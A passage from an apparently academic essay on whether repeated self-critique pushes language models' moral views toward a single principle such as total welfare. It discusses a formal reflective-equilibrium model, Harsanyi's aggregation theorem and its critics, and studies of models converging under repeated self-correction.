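Steps 5 and 6 change nothing. The agent now has one principle, and it has kept three of its five initial judgments, dropped one and reversed another. Its position is a full reflective equilibrium, the paper's highest grade, because no other position has a higher Z and the principle implies all of the agent's judgments and nothing else.

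But the random choice in step 1 decided which judgments survived. If the agent had picked s1 and s7, it would have ended with s1 as its only principle, having dropped s7 and reversed s6. That position has the same Z and is also a full equilibrium. Of the five initial judgments, only s5 survives in both positions. One reason to run a loop more than once is that a single run would show steady improvement towards a perfectly coherent view, with no sign that a different random choice would have led to a contrary one.

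Beisbart and colleagues regard results like this as successes. They say that the final positions seem more justified than the initial ones, and that the judgments that disappear typically have few connections to the rest. This is plausible in another of their examples, where the agent starts with s2, s3, s4 and s5. Those judgments contradict each other, so the agent has to give up at least one, and it drops s2, which fits poorly with the others. In case C, the initial judgments were already consistent, so the agent didn't need to give up any of them to avoid a contradiction.

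Case C looks like systematizing drift under the definition in the previous section. The number of principles falls, the score rises, and the agent has no evidence that s3 or s4 is unreliable. s3 is isolated only because the agent happened to pick s2, so its isolation is not a reason to distrust it, even if isolated judgments are more often mistaken. If the agent had picked s1 as the principle, s3 would have been among the best-supported judgments and s7 would have been isolated.

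The rules can also simplify the agent's position without discarding any initial judgment. If the agent starts with only s3, s4 and s5, it adopts s1, which implies all three. Drift arises when no single principle in the pool covers everything the agent believes.

### How much the weights matter

When a position's judgments and theory match exactly, account is perfect and only the other two weights matter. Case C has three such positions worth comparing.

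| Principles | Systematicity lost | Faithfulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| One (s2) | 0 | 4/49 |
| Two (s2, s3) | 1/49 | 1/49 |
| Five (s3 to s7) | 16/49 | 0 |

One principle beats two if 4α<sub>F</sub> is less than α<sub>S</sub> + α<sub>F</sub>, that is, if systematicity weighs more than three times as much as faithfulness. In case C it weighs five and a half times as much. Five principles beat two only if faithfulness weighs more than 15 times as much as systematicity. Between these limits, two principles win. The agent therefore keeps all five judgments as separate principles only in a very narrow range of weights, even though the judgments were consistent to begin with.

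The account weight also affects the result, because the best position need not be an exact match and the agent moves in steps and may stop early. The next table shows where the rules lead from the same five judgments under different weights, again assuming that any tie in step 1 goes to s2 and s3.

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Final principles | Initial judgments kept | Remaining mismatch |
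|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | One | 3 of 5 | None |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | One | 4 of 5 | No principle implies s3 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Two | 4 of 5 | None |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Two | 5 of 5 | The theory contradicts s4 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | Five | 5 of 5 | None |

With weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, the theory shrinks to one principle, but the agent still accepts s3. This resembles the language model described earlier that professes to maximise welfare but still advises people to keep their promises. Someone who looked only at the stated principle would overestimate the loss.

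With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the agent stops at two principles, although the position with one principle has a slightly higher Z. To reach that position, it would have to give up s3 both as a principle and as a judgment, and giving up the principle alone lowers Z. Revising in small steps can thus keep a judgment that a full search would have given up. Such early stops were uncommon in the paper's tests. From 500 random sets of initial judgments, 95 per cent of the processes ended at a position with the highest possible Z, and when the weights varied at random instead, 88 per cent did.

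With weights of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, the largest being on faithfulness, the agent keeps all five initial judgments but also accepts s2, which contradicts one of them. No other position has a higher Z, but Beisbart and colleagues would not call this one an equilibrium, because they require judgments and theory to be consistent with each other.

The paper leaves open which weights are right. It suggests that they might be part of what reflective equilibrium means, vary with the topic, or be chosen by each agent, though it acknowledges that the last option could make the method seem arbitrary. Old disputes about the method also depend on the choice of weights. For example, Brandt complained that the method was too conservative, but in the formal model its conservatism depends on the weight given to faithfulness.

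### Full marks for any single principle

The formula for systematicity gives every theory with one principle a score of 1, whatever the size of the theory's content, because k − 1 is zero. A principle that settles every question in the pool therefore scores the same as one that implies only itself. *Alternative Systematicity Measures*, an appendix to a 2024 technical report on the formal model, identifies this problem and proposes several replacement formulas.

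The six judgments J1 to J6 from the previous section illustrate the defect. Suppose the pool contains these judgments, the principle "maximise total welfare" and their negations. The principle implies J1, that one should save five people rather than one, and contradicts the other five. With the weights of case C, the agent adopts J1 as its entire theory in step 1, rather than the welfare principle. Both options get the maximum score for systematicity, but J1 fits the initial judgments slightly better because it leaves the other five open and implies nothing outside the initial set.

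In step 2, the agent drops four of the five judgments that J1 does not imply. It keeps one, chosen at random, because the penalty for losing another would now be too high. After that, nothing changes. The agent's whole moral theory is "save five people rather than one", and its only other judgment might be that parents may favour their own children. The agent has gone from six judgments to one principle without adopting a grand moral theory, and Z has risen from 0.82 to 0.96.

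One of the replacement formulas in *Alternative Systematicity Measures*, (m − k)/(N − 1), counts only what a theory implies beyond its own principles. By this measure, J1 scores 0 as a theory and the welfare principle scores 1, so the agent adopts the welfare principle in step 1. It then reverses four of its initial judgments and keeps one that contradicts the theory. The new formula removes the absurd result but favors whichever principle has the most implications, which in this pool is the welfare principle.

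In case C, the same formula has the opposite effect. The principle s2 alone is now as systematic as the pair s2 and s3, because an extra principle that implies only itself adds 1 to both m and k. The agent therefore has no reason to drop s3 in step 3. It ends with two principles and keeps four of its five judgments.

*Alternative Systematicity Measures* treats this indifference as a fault. It calls a principle ad hoc if adding it to a theory contributes nothing to the theory's content except the principle itself, and proposes that such additions should lower systematicity. This is reasonable in science, where anyone can rescue a bad theory by listing exceptions, but more contentious in ethics. If a pluralist adds a duty to keep promises because nothing else in the theory explains why promises matter, that duty may well count as ad hoc. A measure that satisfies the proposal lowers a theory's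 systematicity for each independent duty, regardless of whether the duty is genuine. The appendix presents its proposals as preliminary and reports no simulations with the new formulas.

The result also depends on what counts as a single sentence. Suppose the pool for the six judgments also included "do whatever Ross's list requires", which implies all six. The agent would adopt it at once, keep every judgment and reach a perfect Z of 1, although the sentence counts as one principle only because it refers to a whole list. Beisbart and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest leaving complicated principles out of the pool. That is sensible, but whoever compiles the pool then decides in advance which theories count as simple.

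### Larger simulations

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the rules on a much larger scale. They generated 200 random sets of arguments for pools of six to nine sentences, not counting negations, and combined them with random initial judgments, 36 settings of the weights and four versions of the model, for a total of 576,000 combinations. Where the original rules call for a random choice, their program followed every option, which produced more than four million runs.

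Ties were common in the original version of the model. Freivogel and Cacean counted about 715,000 positions with the highest possible Z across 144,000 combinations, or roughly five per combination. This average does not measure how much those positions differ from one another, but it suggests that the tie in case C is not peculiar to that example.

They also counted outcomes they call trivial, in which the agent ends with one principle and one judgment. In the original version, these made up 0.9 per cent of the best positions. This is weak evidence that drift is rare, because the count leaves out most endings with a single principle. Case C ends with six judgments and the J1 example with two, so neither would count as trivial. *Alternative Systematicity Measures* notes that final positions frequently have the maximum systematicity, which only a theory with one principle can reach under the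 original formula.

Two of the four versions use linear formulas, in which each mismatch counts as much as the last. Freivogel and Cacean included them because the original paper gives no reason for squaring. The change makes collapse easier. In case C, one principle beats two as soon as systematicity weighs more than faithfulness, whereas with squaring it must weigh more than three times as much. Trivial outcomes rose to 8.1 per cent of the best positions, and with some weights they made up nearly half.

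The linear versions also have a sharp tipping point. If account weighs even slightly more than faithfulness, the judgments in every best position match the theory exactly, whereas the agent keeps all of its initial judgments if faithfulness weighs slightly more. In the original version, the result changes gradually between these extremes. A conclusion about how strongly a loop preserves initial judgments can therefore depend on a mathematical detail that nobody has justified.

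Freivogel and Cacean left out weights of zero because these "break" the model. With no weight on faithfulness, the best positions are all the theories with exactly one principle, each paired with the judgments it implies. All are equally good, whatever the agent believed at the start. This case is the model's closest counterpart to a self-critique loop that compares its current verdicts only with its current principles. The initial judgments may still influence where the agent ends up, because the first theory has to fit them, but after that there is no penalty for departing from them.

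Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about which version is best. The results depended heavily on pool size and the weights, and even nine sentences are far fewer than a real moral debate involves.

### From the formal model to language models

Some of the model's simplifications make its agent less likely to stay pluralist than a careful person would be. For example, all judgments count equally, so the agent cannot do what Oona did and protect the ones it is surest of. Beisbart and colleagues say they left out such differences to keep the model simple and could easily add them.

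The model also assumes, for simplicity, that a principle supports a judgment only by implying it. Ross's duties only count for or against an act, so his list would imply few verdicts in a sentence pool and get a low score for account, whereas "maximise total welfare" implies a verdict in every case once the totals are known. The authors suggest that the arguments could include weaker, non-deductive support, but leave this to future work.

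The pool is also fixed, so the agent, unlike a language model, cannot think of a new principle halfway through or come across a case that makes it doubt the principle it has adopted. A language model could qualify the welfare principle when it notices J2, the judgment about killing a patient for organs, and end with a principle that is in neither of the two pools above. It could also invent new arguments against J2.

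Nobody has shown that a language model computes anything like Z. In a self-critique prompt, the developer asks the model to find contradictions or give better answers, but assigns no weights. Nor does the model compare all 2,187 possible sets of judgments about seven sentences, as the agent in case C does. In two of Freivogel and Cacean's versions, the agent can change only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how a loop proceeds, but it still calculates an exact score for every option. The weights are at best a loose analogy for what a loop's instructions emphasise. A developer who asks for consistency and brevity, and never shows the model its first answers again, is doing something similar to setting the weight on faithfulness close to zero. Only experiments on language models can show whether such a loop behaves like the agent in case C.

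## Why aggregate welfare is a likely endpoint, and why consistency does not require it

In the formal model, whether an agent ends up with total welfare as its only principle depends on how the scoring rules treat simple theories. A theorem by Harsanyi seems to lead to total welfare more directly. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he argued that anyone who ranks risky options consistently and respects what is good for each individual must rank them by a sum of individual utilities. He later claimed, in *Bayesian Decision Theory, Rule Utilitarianism, And Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (1979), that these requirements "inescapably" lead to a utilitarian morality. If he was right, a self-critique loop that turns a model into a utilitarian has corrected the model's reasoning, and we shouldn't call the change drift.

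The theorem filled a gap in the argument for utilitarianism. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves points out that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on each person but never explained why they should add these effects instead of combining them some other way. John Stuart Mill said little more about this.

### Harsanyi's theorem

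The theorem is about prospects, which are options whose outcomes may depend on chance. It has three premises:

- Each individual's ranking of prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking of prospects obeys the same axioms.
- If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are morally equally good.

Harsanyi wrote about what people prefer, while many philosophers now write about what is good for them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, take the second approach and list four axioms:

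- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when we add the same chance of C to both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B if the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B if the chance of A is small enough.

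If a ranking obeys all four, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The three premises imply that the moral ranking can be represented by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut has a utility of 0. Suppose that an apple is as good for Ann as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut. Its utility for her is then 0.6. A strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Bob. On the moral scale, giving each of them a banana is worth 1 and giving each of them a coconut is worth 0. They then calculate the moral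 value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob the strawberry and Ann a coconut. Either way, each person has an even chance of the nicer fruit, so the third premise makes the two tosses morally equal.
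2. The moral ranking uses expected utility, so the value of giving out both fruits must equal the value of giving Ann alone her apple plus the value of giving Bob alone his strawberry.
3. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's prospects matter. Giving her the apple is then worth 0.6 times as much as giving her a banana. If giving Ann alone a banana has a moral value of 0.5, the apple is worth 0.3. If the same holds for Bob, his strawberry is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

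The total is 0.7, which is Ann's utility times her weight plus Bob's utility times his.

The first step is more open to dispute than it looks. In the first toss, Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while in the second, one of them always does better than the other. Someone who cares about equality between people may prefer the first toss, and Greaves counts this among the principled reasons for rejecting a premise of this kind.

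The proof does not require the two weights to be equal. If Ann's were 0.8 and Bob's 0.2, all three premises would still hold. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2012) therefore calls the results "weighted utilitarian" rules. The third premise as stated above even allows negative weights, so an agent that consistently preferred less welfare would satisfy it. To make the weights positive, we have to add that a prospect is morally better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

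To get equal weights, we must also assume impartiality, meaning that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This assumes that we can compare one person's well-being with another's. Impartiality also excludes J4, the judgment that one may save one's own child over two strangers. A parent who gives her child a weight of 3 and each stranger a weight of 1 will save the child without violating any of the three original premises. *Contractarian ethics and Harsanyi's two justifications of utilitarianism* (2013) similarly claims that Harsanyi's arguments fail without his demand for an impersonal standpoint, which is far from a weak constraint on rational individuals.

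### A fair lottery

The economist Peter Diamond raised an early objection to the second premise, that the moral ranking obeys the axioms. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), he thought that a fair lottery can be better than simply choosing someone. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give the example of one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin.

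| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
| Choose Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

If it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as simply choosing one of them, since the outcome is equally good however the coin lands. Anyone who thinks the toss is better therefore has to reject the second premise. But a doctor who favours the toss isn't contradicting herself, because she can think the outcomes are equally good and also care about each patient's chances.

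Defenders of the premise, following the philosopher John Broome, reply that her description of the outcomes leaves out how the recipient was chosen. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" may be better than "Ann gets the kidney because the doctor picked her", and if the two outcomes differ in value, the axioms allow her to prefer the toss. Utilitarians can allow it too, if being treated unfairly makes Bob's life go worse. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply but question whether we can redescribe the outcomes without creating contradictions elsewhere. The reply also makes the axioms less useful for excluding plural values, because if an outcome can include how it came about, it can also include a broken promise or an ignored refusal.

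Bradley and Stefánsson consider dropping expected utility theory for the patients instead. If an even chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each of them, tossing the coin has a total value of 1.2 and choosing Ann has a value of 1. Someone who adds up the value of people's prospects would then toss the coin. This is still a kind of utilitarianism, but it gives up Harsanyi's first premise. Bradley and Stefánsson find that the most commonly defended alternatives to expected utility theory can produce this result only with ad hoc assumptions, and that a theory in which people value chances for their own sake does better.

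The continuity axiom also rules out some consistent views. Suppose someone thinks that a surgeon must never kill a patient for organs, and that no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of the surgeon doing so. Let A be a small benefit, B the status quo and C the killing. The axiom implies that some gamble between A and C is better than B. This person denies that, which is extreme but not inconsistent.

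The premises also become harder to combine when nobody knows the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems hold under risk but do not extend to uncertainty, where individuals may assess the chances differently. For example, two friends might bet their savings on a match, each confident of winning. Both want the bet, but an onlooker knows it will ruin one of them and may think the other's gain will not make up for that. Respecting what everyone wants beforehand then conflicts with judging by the outcomes. Many real moral questions, such as whether to approve a risky new technology, involve similar disagreements about probabilities.

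### Utility and welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that even if we accept all the premises, including impartiality, the conclusion is still not utilitarianism. The theorem adds up utilities, which the proof derives from how people's good responds to risk. These can differ from the welfare that utilitarians add up, because equal increases in a person's welfare need not produce equal increases in their utility.

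Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. One patient has a welfare of 1 and another has 16, and a doctor can raise the first to 4 or the second to 20. Treating the better-off patient adds more welfare, 4 units instead of 3. But treating the worse-off patient adds more utility, because it raises that patient's utility from 1 to 2, while treating the better-off patient raises theirs only from 4 to about 4.5. This is J6, the judgment that we should favour the worse-off patient at a small cost in total benefit, and it satisfies every premise of the theorem. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits to the worse off should get extra weight.

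The theorem does restrict prioritarians, however. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that it links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. A prioritarian who uses the square root must also hold that a guaranteed welfare of 5 is better for a person than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Many people would gladly accept that implication.

Harsanyi rejected Sen's objection. In a reply that Greaves quotes, he called Sen's refusal to treat these utilities as welfare an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had good reason to miss it. In her view, words like "well-being" were always somewhat vague about amounts. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this vagueness with boxes. We may be able to tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. Expected utility theory offers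 one way to define "twice as much welfare", and if we adopt that definition, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is a sum of welfare.

Greaves may well be right about the word, but a self-critique loop revises verdicts. On her reading, the doctor who treats the worse-off patient can count as maximising total welfare, properly measured. A model could then accept Harsanyi's conclusion and keep J6. A critic that uses the theorem to make the model reverse J6 assumes a particular scale of welfare without arguing for it.

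Other defenders try to show that utility rises in proportion to welfare. This would follow if people should be neutral about risks to their welfare, so that an even chance of doubling it or losing it all is as good as keeping it unchanged. Broome considers this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for neutrality, which is that the theorem and impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality may then seem the least arbitrary choice. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions. They then prove that anyone else who meets the conditions must rank social states by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This is a serious answer to Sen, but a prioritarian can reject the assumption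 about lotteries.

### What excludes promises and rights

The third premise prevents promises and rights from mattering in themselves. In the earlier example of a promise to a dying friend that nobody else heard, suppose that keeping it and breaking it would be equally good for everyone. The third premise then implies that it does not matter morally which you do. Someone who thinks the promise matters in itself has to reject that premise, but she can still compare every option, rank them transitively and treat risks as the axioms require.

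Harsanyi defended the premise as a form of individualism, meant to keep out "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". That is appealing if we think of a ruler who sacrifices citizens for national glory. But the premise also excludes claims that belong to individuals, such as your friend's claim that you keep the promise or a patient's right to refuse treatment, whenever honouring them makes nobody better off.

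Defenders of aggregate welfare reply, with good reason, that anyone who gives weight to something other than people's good will sometimes choose an option that is worse for everyone. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how an AI system should combine people's preferences, argues that any alternative to adding up utilities can lead the system to a choice that is bad for every member of the population, so people who dislike adding them up had "better learn to like it".

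Those who accept J5, that one should respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment, already accept some choices of this sort. Suppose a patient without relatives refuses, for religious reasons, a blood transfusion that would give her a longer and happier life. If happiness is what makes her life go well, respecting her refusal is worse for her and better for nobody, yet most doctors would respect it. Rights also conflict with everyone's good less often than the argument suggests, because people can waive them. If your friend is glad to release you from a promise, you can break it without wronging him.

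A defender can instead say that the patient's good is getting what she wants, or that breaking your promise to the friend is bad for him even if he never finds out. The third premise is then consistent with both judgments. But the sum now includes respect for refusals and kept promises, so it no longer supports a model that counts only happiness or health.

Popular accounts of the theorem tend not to distinguish its premises from consistency. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* compares moral choice to a group picking a restaurant by adding up everyone's scores, and presents this as the only "reasonable" way for a group to decide. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* is more careful, treating the step from assumptions to conclusion as secure but the assumptions as open to debate. Language models learn from text of both kinds. A model that reviews its own answers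 might therefore cite Harsanyi as proof that valuing promises is inconsistent, although the theorem does not prove this.

### A coherent plural ranking

An agent can be perfectly coherent with more than one basic value. For example, it could score each option by its total welfare, minus 3 if the option violates someone's consent.

| Option | Total welfare | Violates consent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
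| A | 7 | Yes | 4 |
| B | 3 | No | 3 |
| C | 5 | Yes | 2 |
| D | 1 | No | 1 |

Option C has more welfare than B but ranks below it, because the violation reduces C's score from 5 to 2. The ranking is complete and transitive because it orders options by numerical score. If the agent ranks gambles by their average score, it also obeys independence and continuity, and so satisfies Harsanyi's second premise.

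It breaks only the third. Suppose two options give each person the same welfare, totaling 3, but one violates someone's consent. If welfare is all that makes a life go well, the two options are equally good for everyone, but the one that violates consent scores 0 and the other scores 3.

Philosophers often defend the axioms by arguing that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money, because someone can charge it a small fee for each trade around the cycle until it holds what it started with. An agent that uses the scores above can't be exploited this way, because it pays only for trades that move it to a higher-scoring option.

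The choice of 3 as the penalty, rather than 2 or 30, is arbitrary here, but utilitarians have to make similar choices when they measure welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several methods. One is to find how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, assuming that well-being adds up over time. Another is to count barely noticeable steps of pleasure, so that a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income. These methods can give different totals. A pluralist who adds a weight for consent has more to justify than a utilitarian, but consistency alone doesn't determine the weights for either of them.

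Ross would have another objection to the fixed penalty, because he thought the importance of a duty depends on the case. Taking someone's kidney without consent is surely worse than taking their photograph. We could make the penalty vary with the seriousness of the violation, and the ranking would be just as coherent, but it would also be just as coherent with no penalty. We cannot determine from consistency alone whether consent matters, so a critic that removes the penalty needs a moral argument for doing so.

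### Sequences of small trade-offs

Some sequences of trade-offs expose a contradiction in many people's judgments about harm, whereas Harsanyi's theorem does not expose one in plural moral views. In the 1990s, the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin described sequences in which a pain becomes slightly milder at each step but lasts much longer. We can build a similar sequence by increasing the number of people instead of the duration.

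In the first outcome, one person suffers a day of agony, at level 10 on a scale of pain. In the next, ten people suffer at level 9 for a day, then a hundred people at level 8, and so on. After nine steps, a billion people have a mild headache, at level 1. At each step, most people would say the new outcome is worse, because the pain is nearly as bad and ten times as many people suffer it. By transitivity, the billion headaches are worse than the agony. Yet many people are confident that they would rather spare one person the agony than spare any number of people a mild headache.

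Transitivity, the nine judgments about the steps, and the judgment about the agony cannot all be true. A model that accepts all of them is inconsistent, and it can resolve the inconsistency in three ways.

It can accept that the headaches are worse. This is the utilitarian answer, since the total amount of pain increases at every step.

It can reject one of the steps. Perhaps no number of people in pain at level 4 could outweigh one person in pain at level 5, because level 5 is where pain stops someone from doing anything else. Critics find such a line suspicious, since the pains on either side feel almost the same. The line may also be vague, in which case some step is wrong but nobody can say which.

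Or it can reject transitivity and keep all ten judgments. Rachels argued that "better than" is not transitive, and Temkin took the possibility very seriously. Rejecting transitivity has serious drawbacks, because an agent that prefers each outcome to the next in a cycle has no best option and is open to the series of losing trades described above. It would also get a lower coherence score if the score checks for cycles.

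A self-critique loop will probably reach the utilitarian answer most easily. If the model compares the outcomes two at a time, it will accept each step without considering where the sequence leads, and a later round can then use nine of its own answers as grounds for changing the tenth. Reversing the verdict on the agony and rejecting one step would each mean giving up exactly one initial judgment. But reversing the verdict is easier because it follows from the model's earlier answers, while rejecting a step requires an explanation of what is special about that step.

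A model that takes this route has accepted that enough small pains can outweigh a large one, but this does not make it a utilitarian. It may still think that consent, promises and fairness matter. The scoring rule above allows for this, since it adds up welfare, as utilitarianism does, and then subtracts a penalty. The loop would need a further argument to reach "only total welfare counts".

### A verdict in every case

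Completeness is the axiom that fits Ross's theory least well. A person with several duties and no formula for weighing them will sometimes think that neither of two options is better, and a critic may record this as a gap that the AI model should fill. "Maximise total welfare" leaves no such gaps once the totals are known. The formal model has the same bias, since gaps lower the score for account.

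But having no verdict differs from having two contradictory ones. Suppose you must choose between keeping a promise to a dying friend and helping a neighbour through a crisis, and you cannot say that either is better. The options do not seem equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it better, and it would be odd to think that you should help the neighbour because she will also give you a lift home. The considerations seem too different for such fine comparisons. If pluralists are right about this conflict, a model that reports that the options are neither better, worse nor equal is describing it accurately.

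Even research in Harsanyi's tradition does not always require completeness. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas use preorders to set up the problem of combining individual rankings. Preorders are rankings that must be transitive but may leave some pairs uncompared. When an agent must choose between two options it cannot compare, it can take either without claiming that its choice is better. Over a series of choices, it could swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

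A pluralist who wants a verdict in every case can also add weights, as in the scoring rule for consent. This becomes a problem when the model has to justify the weights under critique. The easiest way to justify how much promises count against pain is to measure both in terms of a third thing, and welfare is an obvious candidate because nearly every moral conflict affects it. If the model justifies its weights this way, promises count only for the welfare they produce, and a request for a decision procedure has led it to drop promise-keeping as a separate value.

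In *Deep Pragmatism*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2013) gives a practical reason for wanting such a measure. He imagines two tribes of herders, one collectivist and one individualist, who come to share a pasture. Each tribe's moral instincts work well among its own members but give no way to settle disputes between tribes. Greene recommends utilitarianism as a "common currency" because he thinks people from any tribe could live with its two basic ideas, that the quality of people's lives matters and that nobody's well-being matters more than anyone else's. He admits that utilitarianism has counterintuitive implications, but argues that we should often distrust the instincts that make us resist them, an argument discussed in a later section.

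The developer of a widely used model faces a problem like Greene's, because the model's users disagree about morality. A tribe that considers a broken oath wrong whatever its effects won't see answers in terms of welfare as neutral, though they may seem neutral to others, because converting the oath into units of happiness already decides the dispute against that tribe. Agreeing that everyone's welfare matters also commits people to much less than agreeing that only welfare matters.

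### Other possible endpoints

If the pressure to simplify were the only force, a loop could end with a principle other than aggregate welfare. Wei Dai, who described moral simplification before Ngo did, noticed that some people become utilitarians while others with seemingly similar intuitions become egoists, who believe they should pursue only their own interests. He suggested that people may hold the same intuitions with different strengths, so different theories fit them best. Alternatively, they may adopt the first theory that fits well enough, and that theory then weakens the intuitions that would have led them to another.

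Egoism is as consistent as utilitarianism, but it is an unlikely endpoint for a model that starts with judgments such as J1 to J6, since nearly all of them are about what we owe to other people. A rule against harm is a more plausible alternative. "Never harm anyone" implies J2, that a surgeon must not kill a patient for organs, and also J5 if unwanted treatment counts as harm. It leaves the other four judgments open if failing to help someone does not count as harming them.

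The formal model counts a judgment as a mismatch whether the theory contradicts it or leaves it open, so the rule against harm has four mismatches and the welfare principle, which fits only J1, has five. We can compare the two as first theories by putting both in a pool with the six judgments and using the weights from case C. The rule against harm scores higher under the original formula for systematicity, but the welfare principle scores higher under the replacement formula, which rewards a theory for what it implies beyond its own principles. Aggregate welfare is therefore a likely endpoint mainly for a critic that favors theories that answer every question. A critic that prioritized avoiding contradictions with the initial judgments would have little reason to choose it.

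Another rival to total welfare comes from a thought experiment that Harsanyi and Rawls both used. They asked how a person would want society arranged if she did not know which member she would be. Harsanyi assumed that she has an equal chance of being anyone and uses expected utility theory, and he concluded that she would want the highest sum of utilities. Rawls thought she would make the worst position as good as possible. If one arrangement gives two people 4 units of welfare each, and another gives one of them 9 and the other nothing, Rawls's rule favours the first and maximising total welfare favours the second. As Greaves notes, Rawls had to depart from standard decision theory to reach his answer. A critic that treats expected utility as part of rationality will therefore steer the model towards Harsanyi's.

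Dai's second explanation suggests that the order of the cases could also matter. A loop that starts with J1 may adopt "save the most people" and then treat the surgeon's refusal to kill as an exception that needs defending. If it starts with J2 and J5, it may adopt "never harm anyone" and then treat helping the larger number as optional.

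## What repeated self-revision does to language models' stated values

The agent in the formal model always reaches a fixed point, and with the weights of case C it ends with a single principle. There is no such proof for language models. When a model revises a text many times, researchers have seen the text shrink in some cases, grow in others as the model adds clauses and exceptions, and in others soon stop changing in any way that matters. But none of these researchers gave a model a set of considered moral judgments and recorded which ones it dropped, so their results are only indirect evidence about systematizing drift.

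### Settling

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated an instruction after each of a model's answers, for five or ten rounds. The instruction gave only a general goal, such as avoiding stereotypes, and did not point to any fault in the answer. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, did four text tasks: answering multiple-choice questions that reveal social bias, defending against prompts designed to elicit harmful content, producing text without toxic language, and writing sentences that use a given list of concepts. GPT-4 did two tasks with images.

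Performance improved on every task and then levelled off, usually after the first round on multiple-choice tasks and after about six rounds on detoxifying text. To explain this, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell toxic from non-toxic text and used it to find a matching direction in the model's internal activations. Over successive rounds, the activations settled on the non-toxic side. The model's uncertainty also fell, meaning that the answers it might give to the same prompt differed less in meaning. They propose that the instruction activates a moral concept, which reduces uncertainty, and that a less uncertain model varies its answers less.

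To test the link between concept and uncertainty, Liu and colleagues picked random pairs of rounds and predicted from the change in activations whether uncertainty had gone up or down. They were right 83 per cent of the time. This is a strong association, but activations and uncertainty both change over the rounds, so the repeated instruction could be causing each change separately.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that whether convergence is "desirable", as they call it, depends on the instruction. When they replaced the moral instructions with immoral ones, the activations settled as before, but on the toxic side, and ended up more toxic than with no instruction. When they inserted immoral instructions only in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activations turned more toxic at once, despite the moral instructions in earlier rounds. Convergence therefore means that an instruction has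 had most of its effect, whether that effect is good or bad.

We know that Zephyr's answers improved because Liu and colleagues could measure toxicity and bias separately from convergence. They also found that the model's calibration improved on the bias questions, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. This is evidence of progress, but measuring calibration requires knowing the right answers. Without them, we can't tell whether falling uncertainty is an improvement, since a model can also become certain that a surgeon should kill one patient to save five. The tasks were also simple because removing toxic language rarely requires choosing between two things that matter, so a model could do it perfectly without weighing a promise against a benefit.

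Texts with no moral content settle in much the same way. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. With randomness set as low as possible, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged. This took 2.6 rounds on average. A different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten of the abstracts. It picked the final version as better every time and reported no loss of technical meaning.

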